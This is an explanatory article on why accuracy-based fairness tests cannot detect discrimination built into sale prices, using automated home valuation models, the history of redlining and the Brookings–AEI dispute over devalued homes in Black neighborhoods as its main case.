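# Fairness tests for models trained on outcomes shaped by discrimination, with home valuation as the main case

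## How home valuation models learn from sale prices

A predictive model learns from records of past outcomes, and its builders usually judge it by how closely its predictions match other records of the same kind. Most fairness tests compare the model's errors for one group with its errors for another. Both methods treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If discrimination helped produce those outcomes, a model can match them closely, with equal errors for every group, and still repeat the discrimination.

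An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a home's value from data on the property and on past sales. The outcome it learns from, which machine-learning researchers call the label, is the price at which a home sold. Millions of these prices are on record in the United States. The country also has a long, documented history of racial discrimination over who could buy a home, where, and with what credit.

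### From offer to recorded sale

A sale begins when a buyer and a seller sign a contract at an agreed price, called the contract price. If the buyer needs a mortgage, the lender orders an appraisal, a licensed person's opinion of the home's value, to check whether the home would cover the debt if the buyer stopped paying. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, describes the process. The lender selects the appraiser, often through a management company, and usually passes the fee on to the buyer. The appraiser sees the contract price before valuing the home, because professional standards require it.

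The lender must then base the loan on the contract price or the appraisal, whichever is lower. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000, with $80,000 down and a loan of $320,000, which is 80% of the price. If the appraisal is $380,000, the lender treats the same loan as 84% of the home's value, and the buyer may face a higher interest rate or have to buy mortgage insurance. Getting back to 80% would take another $16,000 in cash from the buyer. Otherwise the buyer and seller can renegotiate the price, or the sale can fall through.

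Researchers concentrate on low appraisals, those below the contract price, because an appraisal at or above it changes almost nothing. Grodzicki and colleagues studied 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019 and found that 8.3% were low, typically by nearly 5%, while 28.6% equaled the contract price exactly and 63.1% exceeded it. Independent opinions would hardly match the contract price that often by chance, so many appraisers evidently treat it as a target.

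When a sale closes, the county records the deed. In most states the price also becomes public, but about a dozen, including Texas, do not require the buyer and seller to disclose it. Real estate agents enter the price in a multiple listing service, a database that local agents share. An AVM learns from these final prices, which appraisals may already have affected. A low appraisal can lead the buyer and seller to renegotiate a lower price, or it can cause the sale to fall through, in which case the AVM has no sale price to learn from.

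### How an appraiser uses comparable sales

Appraisers have three standard ways to value a home, based on the cost of building it, the rent it could earn, or recent sales of similar nearby homes, called comparable sales. For houses, they usually use comparable sales. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, require this method for the loans they buy. Together they buy more than a third of all US mortgages, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), so the method is close to a national standard.

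Grodzicki and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. The appraiser gathers information on the home, usually with a site visit.
2. The appraiser picks comparable sales. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac want at least three that have closed, and the average report has about five, at an average distance of 0.8 miles.
3. For each difference between a comparable home and the home in question, the appraiser assigns a dollar adjustment.
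4. Adding up the adjustments gives each comparable sale an adjusted price.
5. The appraiser settles on one value in light of the adjusted prices.

An appraiser valuing the $400,000 house from the earlier example might compare it with three homes that have sold. One sold for $390,000 but has an extra bathroom, which the appraiser thinks local buyers value at $10,000, so its adjusted price is $380,000. The second sold for $365,000 but has no garage, so the appraiser adds $12,000 to get $377,000. The third has an adjusted price of $383,000. The appraiser might reasonably settle on $380,000, or on $383,000 if the third home seems the closest match. There is no formula for choosing the final value, and adjustments average nearly 10% of the contract price, so two competent appraisers can disagree about the same house.

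Since November 2, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have required appraisers to use a new report format, which some lenders had already adopted. According to the home builders' association, NAHB (2026), the format replaces fixed forms with a report that adapts to each property, and has appraisers enter many details as standard data instead of written comments. Appraisers using the new format still rely on the prices of other homes as evidence.

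### How an AVM does a similar job

An AVM draws on far more sales than an appraiser can, and a fitted formula takes the place of the appraiser's judgment. The builder collects a large set of past sales. For each sale *i* there is a list of features *x*ᵢ, such as floor area, bathrooms, age, location and date of sale, and there is the price *P*ᵢ. A computer then searches for the formula *f* that makes the average miss as small as possible, for example by minimizing

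(1/*n*) Σ (log *P*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))²

over all *n* sales. Logarithms make a 10% miss count about the same on a cheap house as on an expensive one. In the simplest models *f* is a weighted sum, with one weight for floor area, one for bathrooms, one for each neighborhood and so on. These weights do the work of the appraiser's adjustments. Nobody tells the computer what a bathroom or a neighborhood is worth. Both figures come out of the prices that buyers paid, and the weight on a neighborhood absorbs whatever made buyers pay more or less there, if the other features do not account for it.

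*AI in Property Valuation* (Engler and Brown, 2023) traces automated valuation models (AVMs) to the 1920s and their commercial growth to the late 1980s. AVM developers moved from simple regressions to machine learning, then to combinations of many models, and recently to software that checks photographs for water damage or a worn roof. The data now include tax assessments, land boundaries, past mortgages, liens and foreclosures.

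The best-known AVM is the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow publishes for about 116 million homes. It is a neural network that uses county and tax assessor records, feeds from hundreds of listing services, and corrections from homeowners. It can use sales from an area as large as a county, while an appraiser would use sales close to the home.

Zillow leaves foreclosure sales out of the prices its Zestimate model learns from because they generally close at a substantial discount, and the Zestimate is supposed to estimate what a home would fetch in a full-value sale. So at least one major developer of valuation models already removes prices it considers distorted. It can do this for foreclosures because the records identify them, but no record identifies sales in which discrimination lowered the price.

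### How builders measure accuracy

To test an automated valuation model (AVM), an analyst waits for homes to sell and compares each estimate with the price. Three measures are common, and five imaginary sales can illustrate them. The ratios of estimate to price for these sales are 0.88, 0.96, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.15.

- **Median percentage error.** Ignoring direction, the misses are 12%, 4%, 2%, 6% and 15%. In order of size, the middle one is 6%.
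- **Share within 10%.** Three of the five estimates are within 10% of the price, so the share is 60%.
- **Median ratio.** The middle ratio is 1.02, so the typical estimate is 2% too high.

The first two measures show how widely estimates scatter, and the third shows whether they tend to be too high or too low relative to the benchmark. The European AVM Alliance, an industry group, calls these dispersion and bias in its *Glossary of Terms & Definitions*. "Bias" in this sense implies nothing about race, and a model without it can still have learned from discriminatory prices.

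For homes on the market, Zillow reported in July 2025 a national median error of 1.83%, with 95% of estimates within 10% of the sale price. For homes off the market, the median error was 7.01%, and only 63% of estimates were within 10%. Estimates for homes on the market are more accurate because they draw on the listing, which normally includes an asking price. Much of that accuracy therefore comes from what the seller and the agent already thought the home would sell for. The off-market error is a better measure of how well the model predicts without an asking price, and it varies by place, from 4.3% in Las Vegas to 11.4% in Pittsburgh.

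Lenders also want to know how far to trust an individual estimate. In the 2005 article *Metrics Matter*, Gordon, Freddie Mac's director of collateral modeling, recommends using the forecast standard deviation, which is the expected spread of sale prices around an estimate. If it is 10%, about 68% of homes should sell within 10% of their estimates. Gordon advises lenders to check this on sales too recent to appear in public records, since the model cannot have been trained on them. Comparing estimates with appraisals is a weaker test, and the estimates tend to look slightly low, as one would expect when most appraisals come in above the contract price.

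Every one of these measures takes the sale price as the truth.

### Where lenders and others use AVMs

Lenders use AVMs to decide on loans and to monitor the homes that secure existing loans. Tax assessors also use them and have their own professional standard, IAAO's *Standard on Automated Valuation Models* (2018). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run proprietary AVMs, as six federal agencies noted in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). That rule has set quality controls for mortgage AVMs since October 2025.

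The two companies also let some borrowers skip the appraisal. Freddie Mac started its waiver program in June 2017. For a purchase, the lender submits the contract price, and Freddie Mac's models assess it using listing data, public records and other historical data. If the loan qualifies and the lender accepts the offer, no appraisal takes place. Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2026) generally requires the company to have an earlier appraisal of the same home on file, and it excludes homes priced at $1 million or more. Fannie Mae then accepts the value the lender submitted.

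In a purchase with an appraisal waiver, the model checks the contract price but does not replace it. The buyer cannot receive a low appraisal, while a buyer whose loan does not qualify for a waiver still can. Who gets waivers therefore matters for fairness, regardless of how accurate the models are.

Waivers covered 28% of the two companies' loans in March 2026, up from 26% in February but well below a peak of nearly 50% in 2021. The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) reports these figures from the American Enterprise Institute's Housing Center. The Appraisal Institute represents appraisers, who lose work to waivers, but the actuarial firm Milliman also puts the share at about a quarter. Refinanced loans account for much of that share. In February 2026, waivers covered 19.9% of Freddie Mac's purchase loans and 11.4% of Fannie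 Mae's, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Residential Appraisals in 2026* (2026).

### Market value, the discrimination-free price and label bias

Appraisers and AVMs are both meant to estimate market value. Fannie Mae's *Definition of Market Value* (2025) describes this as the "most probable price" for a home in an open and competitive market. The definition assumes that the buyer and seller are typically motivated, well informed and acting in their own interest, that the home has had a reasonable time on the market, and that payment is in cash or on comparable terms. It also assumes that special financing and seller concessions have not affected the price, and appraisers must adjust comparable sales for them.

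The definition requires no adjustment for discrimination, though phrases in it such as "fair sale" might seem to exclude a price lowered by prejudice. An appraiser following the definition reports the "most probable" price, which is the lower one if buyers generally pay less for a house because of the race of the people who live around it.

The discrimination-free price is the price a home would have fetched had discrimination not affected it. Nobody ever observes this price, and it depends on which discrimination one imagines away. Removing only the prejudice of today's buyers gives a different figure than also removing decades of refused loans, because with more credit the neighborhood might now have better-kept houses and busier shops.

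Label bias is a systematic gap, differing by group, between the recorded outcome and the quantity it is meant to measure. Let *P* be the recorded price and *P*\* the discrimination-free price. If homes in one neighborhood sell on average for 10% less than *P*\* and homes in another sell for exactly *P*\*, then sale prices are biased labels for *P*\*. In the first neighborhood, a house with a discrimination-free price of $300,000 might sell for $270,000, and an AVM that predicted $270,000 would be scored as having no error. Engler and Brown point out that even an AVM that predicted every sale price perfectly would reflect the discrimination in those prices.

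Whether a label is biased depends on what it is supposed to measure. A lender that wants to know what it could recover by selling the house next month needs *P*, and for that purpose the recorded price is a good label even if prejudice lowered it. Someone asking whether homeowners in two neighborhoods have had the same chance to build wealth needs *P*\*. Some disputes about whether an AVM is fair are about which of these it should estimate.

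### Race in deeds, appraisal and lending

Racial covenants were clauses in property deeds that barred people of named races from buying or occupying a home. The Mapping Prejudice project has traced them through deed records in Minneapolis, where the first dates from 1910. As covenants multiplied, Black residents became concentrated in a few small areas, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Automating Appraisals No Panacea For Removing Bias* (2021). The Supreme Court barred courts from enforcing covenants in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but the wording remains in many deeds.

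Appraisers were taught that race determined value. Frederick Babcock's 1932 textbook *The Valuation of Real Estate* presented the arrival of Black residents as a cause of falling prices. In 1933, the economist Homer Hoyt published a ranking of racial and national groups by their supposed effect on land values in Chicago, with northern Europeans at the top and Black and Mexican residents at the bottom. Babcock later helped write the underwriting manual of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which has insured mortgages since 1934. The manual told valuators to mark down locations exposed to "inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants as protection.

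A second federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps of more than 200 cities in the late 1930s. It graded neighborhoods from A to D and colored the D areas red, the origin of the word "redlining". Its surveyors recorded the race of residents and nearly always gave Black neighborhoods a D. Historians disagree about how many lenders used these maps. The FHA's rules had a more direct effect because they determined which mortgages the government would insure.

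These practices may have moved prices in different directions. Fewer people could buy in neighborhoods without insured mortgages, which would lower prices there. But covenants crowded Black buyers into the few areas open to them, which could raise prices there while the barriers held.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racial discrimination in the sale and financing of homes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race in 1976. The Justice Department sued the main appraisers' organizations that year, and in a 1977 settlement the largest of them agreed to stop teaching that racial uniformity supports home values.

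Neither law reset any prices. Tai Christensen, an executive at a mortgage company, told National Mortgage Professional that comparable sales "grandfather in" the prices of the segregated era, because appraisers value homes in Black neighborhoods against other homes in the same neighborhoods. This is plausible, though Christensen doesn't measure the effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because comparable sales are usually months old, not decades old, and buyers can bid above them. Something has to keep renewing an old discount for it to survive. Buyers may still avoid the neighborhood, or low appraisals may pull contract prices back toward earlier sales. Years without credit may also have made the neighborhood a worse place to live, so that even a buyer with no prejudice would pay less.

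## Why accuracy tests cannot reveal discrimination in the prices themselves

Error parity, the common fairness test for an automated valuation model (AVM), checks whether the model's errors are the same size and in the same direction for each group. Those errors are the differences between the model's predictions and recorded sale prices. Any discount that discrimination puts into the prices also enters the predictions, so it doesn't show up in the errors.

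### A formal model of biased prices

Let *r* be the share of a neighborhood's residents who belong to a racial minority. The recorded price of a house there is

*P* = *P*\* − *d*(*r*) + *ε*

where *P*\* is the discrimination-free price, *d*(*r*) is a discount that depends on the neighborhood's racial makeup, and *ε* is noise that averages zero, such as the effect of a rushed seller or two rival bidders. If *d*(*r*) is zero everywhere, sale prices are noisy labels without label bias. If it grows with *r*, they are biased.

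Given enough sales, an AVM that minimizes squared misses predicts the average price of houses with the same features *x*. Writing E[ · | *x*] for that average,

*f*(*x*) = E[*P* | *x*] = E[*P*\* | *x*] − E[*d*(*r*) | *x*].

If the features include location, they determine *r*, and the last term is the full discount *d*(*r*). The gap between price and prediction is then

*P* − *f*(*x*) = (*P*\* − E[*P*\* | *x*]) + *ε*

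and the discount has dropped out. What remains averages zero in every neighborhood, whether the discount is nothing or $100,000. Measured against *P*\*, the same model is too low by *d*(*r*) on average, but nobody can calculate that error because nobody observes *P*\*. The perfectly accurate AVM that Engler and Brown imagine is the extreme case, in which *f*(*x*) equals *P* for every house. It would leave a fairness test no errors to compare.

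Leaving race out of the features changes little, because location gives it away. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derived a formula for how much of the bias in its labels a model takes up. They imagine editing a person's file so that it seems to belong to a man or to a woman, and they define the model's bias as the average change in its prediction. If the labels contain an error that depends only on the group, then

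model's bias = bias with correct labels + (difference in label error between groups) × (how strongly the features reveal the group).

The last factor is 0 if the edits leave the features uninformative about group and 1 if they switch the apparent group completely. Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the real admissions scores as correct, then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average of *b* points. Their model had no field for gender and read the applications as text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarize a document, but the last factor was still 0.91. Setting *b* = 1 adds a two-point gap to the labels, and the predictions would reproduce about 1.8 points of it. A house's location reveals the racial makeup of its neighborhood almost completely, so an AVM should reproduce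 nearly the whole discount.

### Two houses and two models

Suppose two similar houses would each sell for $300,000 without discrimination. The one on Elm Street, in a mostly white neighborhood, sells for $300,000. The one on Oak Street, in a mostly Black neighborhood, sells for $255,000, or 15% less. A price-matching model predicts these sale prices, while an equal-value model predicts $300,000 for both houses.

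The price-matching model has zero error against the recorded prices, so it passes error parity. The equal-value model fails because it overshoots the recorded Oak Street price by $45,000, or about 18%. However, only the equal-value model predicts both discrimination-free prices correctly.

Now suppose there is no discrimination, and buyers of every race pay $45,000 less on Oak Street because it floods. The data doesn't include flood risk, and the sale prices, features and both models' predictions are the same as before. In this case the price-matching model is right, and a buyer who trusted the equal-value model would overpay.

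| Error on the Oak Street house | Price-matching model ($255,000) | Equal-value model ($300,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the recorded price | 0% | +18% |
| Against the discrimination-free price, if discrimination caused the gap | −15% | 0% |
| Against the discrimination-free price, if flood risk caused the gap | 0% | +18% |

An analyst with sales data can calculate only the first row.

A cruder model that ignored location would predict the average, $277,500, for both houses. That is 7.5% too low for Elm Street and 8.8% too high for Oak Street, so the model fails error parity even though it treats the houses alike. Adding location would fix the errors by valuing Elm Street $45,000 higher than Oak Street. A regulator who rewards error parity therefore encourages developers to match market prices, whatever caused the gap between them.

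For some purposes, valuations should move closer to sale prices. A low valuation hurts an owner who wants to sell or borrow, but it also reduces the owner's property tax. A tax assessor who valued the Oak Street house at $300,000 would tax its owner on about 18% more than the house could sell for. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, acknowledges that racial bias and the legacy of redlining can distort sale prices in non-white neighborhoods. It still recommends bringing assessments closer to those prices, because majority-Black neighborhoods have historically paid too much tax.

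### Why more sales would not settle it

Identification is the question of whether the available data, under stated assumptions, can settle the size of an effect. Here they cannot. Let *D* be the difference between the two houses' discrimination-free prices, and *d* the discount on Oak Street. Sales records reveal only the sum:

*D* + *d* = $45,000.

If discrimination explains the whole $45,000, then *D* = 0 and *d* = $45,000. If flood risk explains it all, then *D* = $45,000 and *d* = 0. A mixture of $15,000 and $30,000 fits as well. So does *D* = −$10,000 with *d* = $55,000, if the Oak Street house is better in some way that nobody recorded. Data from a million more sales on the same streets would make the estimate of the $45,000 more precise but would not show how to divide it between *D* and *d*.

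Better records of which streets flood can help an analyst estimate how much flooding lowers prices and subtract that effect, as long as some mostly white streets flood and some mostly Black streets stay dry. But any remaining gap could still come from schools, traffic noise or upkeep, and the analyst can't be sure of having listed every possible cause. Some of these causes may themselves result from discrimination. If lenders denied a neighborhood credit and its houses decayed, subtracting the effect of decay hides part of the discrimination the analyst set out to measure.

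Isley and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in hiring. Amazon's internal hiring tool marked down résumés containing phrases like "women's chess club captain", and the usual explanation is that it learned this from biased past decisions. They point out that a model could do the same with unbiased labels if its data lacked some job-relevant feature that differs between men and women, because signs of gender would stand in for that feature. Before they added any bias to the scores in their own admissions data, their model rated applications 0.64 points higher, give or take 0.56, when they were edited to look female. This bias nearly vanished when they gave a model a broader set of features. Similarly, the weight an AVM puts on a neighborhood could stand in for unrecorded flood risk.

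Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved a related result that covers a whole class of tests. They call a test oblivious if it uses only the outcome, the prediction and the group, which is all that error parity uses. They construct two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant record, such as an applicant's financial activity, with the applicant's group or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's income, which differs between groups and directly affects the chance of repaying a loan. The first score looks like profiling and the second much less so. But outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds, so every oblivious test must produce the same result for both scores. Even an analyst who sees all the features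 can't tell the two worlds apart without some knowledge of what the features mean or which ones cause which.

Their proof takes the recorded outcome as correct. With home prices, the outcome is in doubt too.

### Experiments with known label errors

Nobody can directly check how far biased prices mislead a fairness test, because the true values are unknown. Researchers who train software to outline objects in images can run a similar check, by treating a set of careful outlines as the truth and testing what happens when they score the software against less careful ones. They call the resulting distortion the "biased ruler" effect.

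In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers raised the level of label corruption in a collection of face photographs from 50% to 75%. The accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted outlines, an apparent improvement, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones. The corrupted labels made the gap look about twice its true size at 50% corruption and much too small at 75%.

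Medical imaging studies also show both kinds of error. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports that a fairness ratio, where 1 means parity between age groups, worsened from 0.871 to 0.815 when the researchers switched from careful outlines to biased ones. *False Confidence* (2026), a study of spine images, used labels from another model in place of experts' outlines. The ratio was then 1.0, but a clinically negligible difference by age became statistically significant because the model-made labels had less noise than the experts' outlines. An AVM developer who checked estimates against another company's AVM would similarly risk mistaking agreement between models for accuracy.

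These experiments used pictures, so we can infer little about houses from the sizes of the effects. But they show that label bias does not always hide disparities, so we cannot correct for it by simply tightening the test by some fixed margin.

### Two assumptions and the tests that follow from them

If the data can't show which of the two stories about Oak Street is true, an analyst has to assume something. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out the two assumptions that most fairness research had made without stating. They distinguish the construct, which is the quantity a decision ought to depend on, from the observation, which is what someone recorded. A college might care about an applicant's grit but have only a survey score. For a fairness claim about home values, the construct is *P*\* and the observation is *P*.

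The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the observation matches the construct, apart from small errors. For houses, this means that the discount is zero and the whole $45,000 is due to something like flood risk.

The second assumption, "we're all equal," is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the construct, so any sizable gap between them in the records comes from how the records arose. This is implausible for raw house prices, since neighborhoods differ in the size and age of their houses. A more plausible version is that houses alike in size, condition and other agreed features have the same discrimination-free price on average, whoever lives nearby. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading, in which the groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control.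 Someone who accepts that old credit refusals left a neighborhood in worse repair could still take this position.

Each assumption leads to its own test. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, proved this connection using a standard they call disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between groups is larger in a model's output than in the construct. A good test should rule out amplification and still pass a perfect model.

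Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, a test that requires people with the same recorded outcome to face the same distribution of predictions whatever their group. For an automated valuation model, houses that sold for $255,000 should get the same spread of valuations in white neighborhoods as in Black ones. The test is closely related to error parity, and a model that predicts every recorded outcome perfectly always passes. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a perfect prediction "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome." That is reasonable when the outcome is a loan default, but much less so when it is a price that prejudice may have lowered.

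If the groups are equal, the suitable test is demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions for each group and does not use the recorded outcomes. For housing, this means comparable houses should get the same valuations on Elm Street and Oak Street. The equal-value model passes this test and the price-matching model fails it, which is the opposite of the result under error parity.

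Either assumption causes problems if it is wrong. Yeom and Tschantz proved that when labels are biased, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparities. If the groups truly differ, any model that satisfies demographic parity must make errors, and more of them the larger the difference is. They also examined predictive parity, which requires that a given prediction mean the same thing for each group. For example, houses valued at $255,000 should sell for similar amounts in both neighborhoods. Predictive parity places almost no limit on the disparity in a model's output, whichever assumption holds.

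In practice a price gap is probably part discrimination and part something else. Yeom and Tschantz cover this case with a number *α* between 0 and 1, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real, and they allow a model's output gap to be at most *α* times the recorded one. Their test covers outcomes that fall into categories, and they left numerical outcomes, such as prices, to later work, but the idea is easy to apply to the two houses. If a third of the $45,000 gap is real, a model may value them up to $15,000 apart, at $300,000 and $285,000. Setting *α* too high lets some discrimination through, and setting it too low reduces accuracy. They suggest that "social research and public dialogue" should determine the value. That is sensible, but *α* is the same quantity that was missing in the identification problem, and it can't be determined from the sales data alone.

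Methods that repair biased labels need a similar input. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) suppose that the true labels were overwritten by someone who was trying to be accurate but was biased against certain groups. To recover the true labels, they assume that these satisfy whichever fairness criterion the analyst has chosen, and that the biased labels are as close to them as the amount of bias allows. When the criterion is demographic parity, the first assumption is again "we're all equal". Their method then reweights the training data, and its guarantee depends on both assumptions. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses a small probabilistic program to describe how bias enters the data, and takes the size of the bias from expert knowledge or from a subset of cases with both biased and unbiased labels. No such subset exists for home prices, though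 outside information such as an experiment or a change in the law can sometimes take its place.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), a team at Facebook that checked the company's own systems, observe in *Fairness On The Ground* that popular fairness measures treat recorded labels as the truth. The alternatives require assumptions about each group's true outcomes or about what caused the bias, and the team found that practitioners usually can't verify the assumptions about causes.

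### When past discrimination does not pass into a model

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that when a past decision-maker discriminated more against a group, a model trained on the results sometimes favors that group more. They call this bias reversal.

The main example is a model that predicts whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband, using records of police searches. The records show outcomes only for people who were searched. Officers also notice things that aren't recorded, such as nervous behavior. Suppose that, among people who look identical in the records, half seem nervous and carry contraband 40% of the time, while the calm half carry it 10% of the time. The true average is 25% for both white and Black pedestrians. Officers search white pedestrians only if they seem nervous, so the model learns a rate of 40% for white pedestrians. Out of prejudice, officers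 search every Black pedestrian, so the model learns a rate of 25% for Black pedestrians. An automated search rule based on this model would target white pedestrians.

In general, the model's prediction for a group is

*μ* + E[*u* | *u* ≥ *T*]

where *μ* is the group's true rate given the recorded features, *u* is the adjustment an officer makes for unrecorded signs, and *T* is the threshold for a search. Prejudice lowers *T*, which brings the second term closer to zero. The argument also works where prejudice produces fewer records. A manager who hires only exceptional Black applicants leaves behind data in which Black employees perform unusually well.

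The reversal depends on what the model predicts. The model reproduces the officers' prejudice if it predicts their decisions to search, or if the analyst fills in "no contraband" for everyone they did not search. Rambachan and Roth confirmed all three patterns in simulations with New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice and withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model ranked fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk when it predicted contraband, and more when it predicted searches.

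These cases differ in whether prejudice affects only which outcomes get recorded or also changes the label itself. Rambachan and Roth's reversal result assumes an accurate label, so it would not cover cases where police planted evidence. Sale prices mostly resemble the cases of inheritance. A buyer and a seller decide the price, so if buyers pay less because of a neighborhood's racial makeup, the label includes that reduction.

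Selection also affects housing data somewhat, since only houses that sell have a recent price. If lenders financed only the best-kept houses in a Black neighborhood, and the data didn't include upkeep, recorded prices there would come from unusually good houses and an AVM would overestimate the rest, offsetting some of the discount. Low appraisals could have the opposite effect by stopping the sales with the highest contract prices and leaving the cheaper ones on record.

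Missing outcomes are easier to handle than biased ones in one respect. A missing yes-or-no outcome can only be yes or no, so an analyst can work through the possibilities and calculate limits on how accurate and how fair a model could be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this without assuming anything about how the outcomes went missing. It also shows that in some cases one replacement model would be more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. An analyst can't set comparable limits on a discount inside a recorded price, because any value of *d* fits the sales if *D* changes to match.

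## Do sale prices reflect discrimination? Evidence from sales records

Sales records alone cannot show how much of a price gap comes from discrimination. Some researchers therefore add data on houses, schools and residents to see how much of the gap these explain. Others study the effects of particular historical practices or follow the same house through several sales.

### The Brookings estimate

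A hedonic price regression has the same form as the simplest AVMs, a weighted sum of a home's features. To look for a racial discount, a researcher adds the neighborhood's racial makeup to the features:

log *P*ᵢ = *a*ₘ + *b*₁*x*₁ᵢ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖᵢ − *δr*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

The *x* terms are recorded features such as rooms and school test scores, *a*ₘ is a base level for each metropolitan area, *r*ᵢ is the Black share of residents, and *e*ᵢ is everything missing from the records. The coefficient *δ* measures how much prices fall as the Black share rises, among homes with the same recorded features. It equals the discount from discrimination only if nothing in *e*ᵢ varies with race and discrimination has not shaped any of the *x* terms.

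The best-known estimate comes from *The Devaluation of Assets in Black Neighborhoods*, by Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger, published in 2018 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They compared home values across census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, using both owners' estimates from census surveys and Zillow's median asking price per square foot. They controlled for 23 variables, including the number of rooms, the year of construction, commuting time, school proficiency, walkability, and counts of libraries, restaurants and gas stations.

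Perry and Rothwell restated the results in Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* (2021). Median home values were 55% lower in majority-Black tracts than in white ones, and the controls reduced the gap to 23%, or $48,000 per home and $156 billion in total. The original study attributed the gap to anti-Black bias, although it said unrecorded differences might explain more of it.

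### The critique from the American Enterprise Institute

Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, reran the regression with data and code that the Brookings team gave them. They kept all 23 controls and added two measures of residents' economic position: the average credit score and the share of home-purchase loans with only one adult borrower. Peter (2022) presented their critique to Congress in *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*.

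| Controls | Gap in asking prices | Gap in owners' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Original 23 | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| With one-borrower share | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| With credit score | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| With both | 1.9% | 7.6% |

Of the 1.9% and 7.6% gaps, only the larger is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Pinto and Peter switched to credit scores for much smaller areas, that control alone reduced the gap in asking prices to about zero.

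Pinto and Peter also questioned whether tracts less than 1% Black were similar enough to majority-Black tracts to compare. The typical median income was 121% of the metropolitan figure in the first group and 58% in the second. When places differ this much, a regression relies heavily on the assumed form of the equation. They therefore compared only tracts with incomes between 60% and 110% of the local median, grouped into narrow income bands. The gap in owners' estimates was then 15.8%, and adding credit scores and the one-borrower share reduced it to a statistically insignificant 3.8%.

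None of the original 23 controls measured closeness to water, which could affect the estimate for Jacksonville, Florida. The Brookings study put the discount there at 47%, among the largest in the country. But 80% of the Jacksonville tracts with almost no Black residents are at or near the water, and most majority-Black tracts are in the inner city.

Pinto and Peter then looked only at tracts less than 1% Black, where they assumed that racial bias could not lower prices. If the 23 controls captured everything else that mattered, the regression should have predicted values there closely. Its predictions were off by 16.2% on average, compared with 23.7% without any controls. Within these tracts, asking prices were 51% lower where the average credit score was 675 than where it was 750. The gap was 29% in 465 tracts that were at least 97.5% white.

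Peter told American Banker that this suggests "it cannot be race" (*In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data*). That conclusion goes too far, because racial discrimination can lower prices in Black neighborhoods even if something else lowers them in white ones. The test does show that the 23 controls miss much of what makes a neighborhood expensive.

Pinto and Peter also ask why more Black buyers don't buy at a 23% discount, if the homes and neighborhoods are otherwise the same. Among Black borrowers in 2019 with incomes above 120% of the local median, only 13% bought in majority-Black tracts. This low share is decent evidence that the neighborhoods differ in ways buyers care about. It doesn't show what caused the differences, and some may result from past discrimination.

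### How Brookings replied

Perry and Rothwell objected that the credit score comes from a proprietary model, which might use a neighborhood's racial makeup as an input. Peter answered by citing a 2007 Federal Reserve report, which found that credit characteristics do not serve as substitutes for race. Perry and Rothwell also considered the one-borrower share a stand-in for race, because 70% of approved Black applicants had no co-applicant, compared with 50% of white applicants.

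When they added controls for median income and education, the estimate fell only from 23% to 22%. Controlling for the size of mortgages relative to home values lowered it to 20%, and adding the one-borrower share lowered it to 15% or 16%. They also used Lasso, a method that drops controls that do little to improve predictions, and got estimates as low as 13%. They could not test credit scores, the control that had mattered most, because they did not have them.

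Perry and Rothwell's better argument compares Black neighborhoods with Latino ones. Latino adults are somewhat less likely than Black adults to have a college degree, but have slightly higher median incomes. When Perry and Rothwell included both groups' population shares, the estimated discounts were 28% for Black neighborhoods and 15% for Latino ones. Controlling for income and education reduced the Latino discount to 3% but left the Black discount at 23%. If income and education fully explained the discounts, the Black discount should have fallen sharply too. Differences in wealth or credit could still explain some of the contrast.

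The Brookings reply was more cautious about causes than the original study. It said "We don't know with any precision" what explains the gap, but still presented discrimination as the best available explanation.

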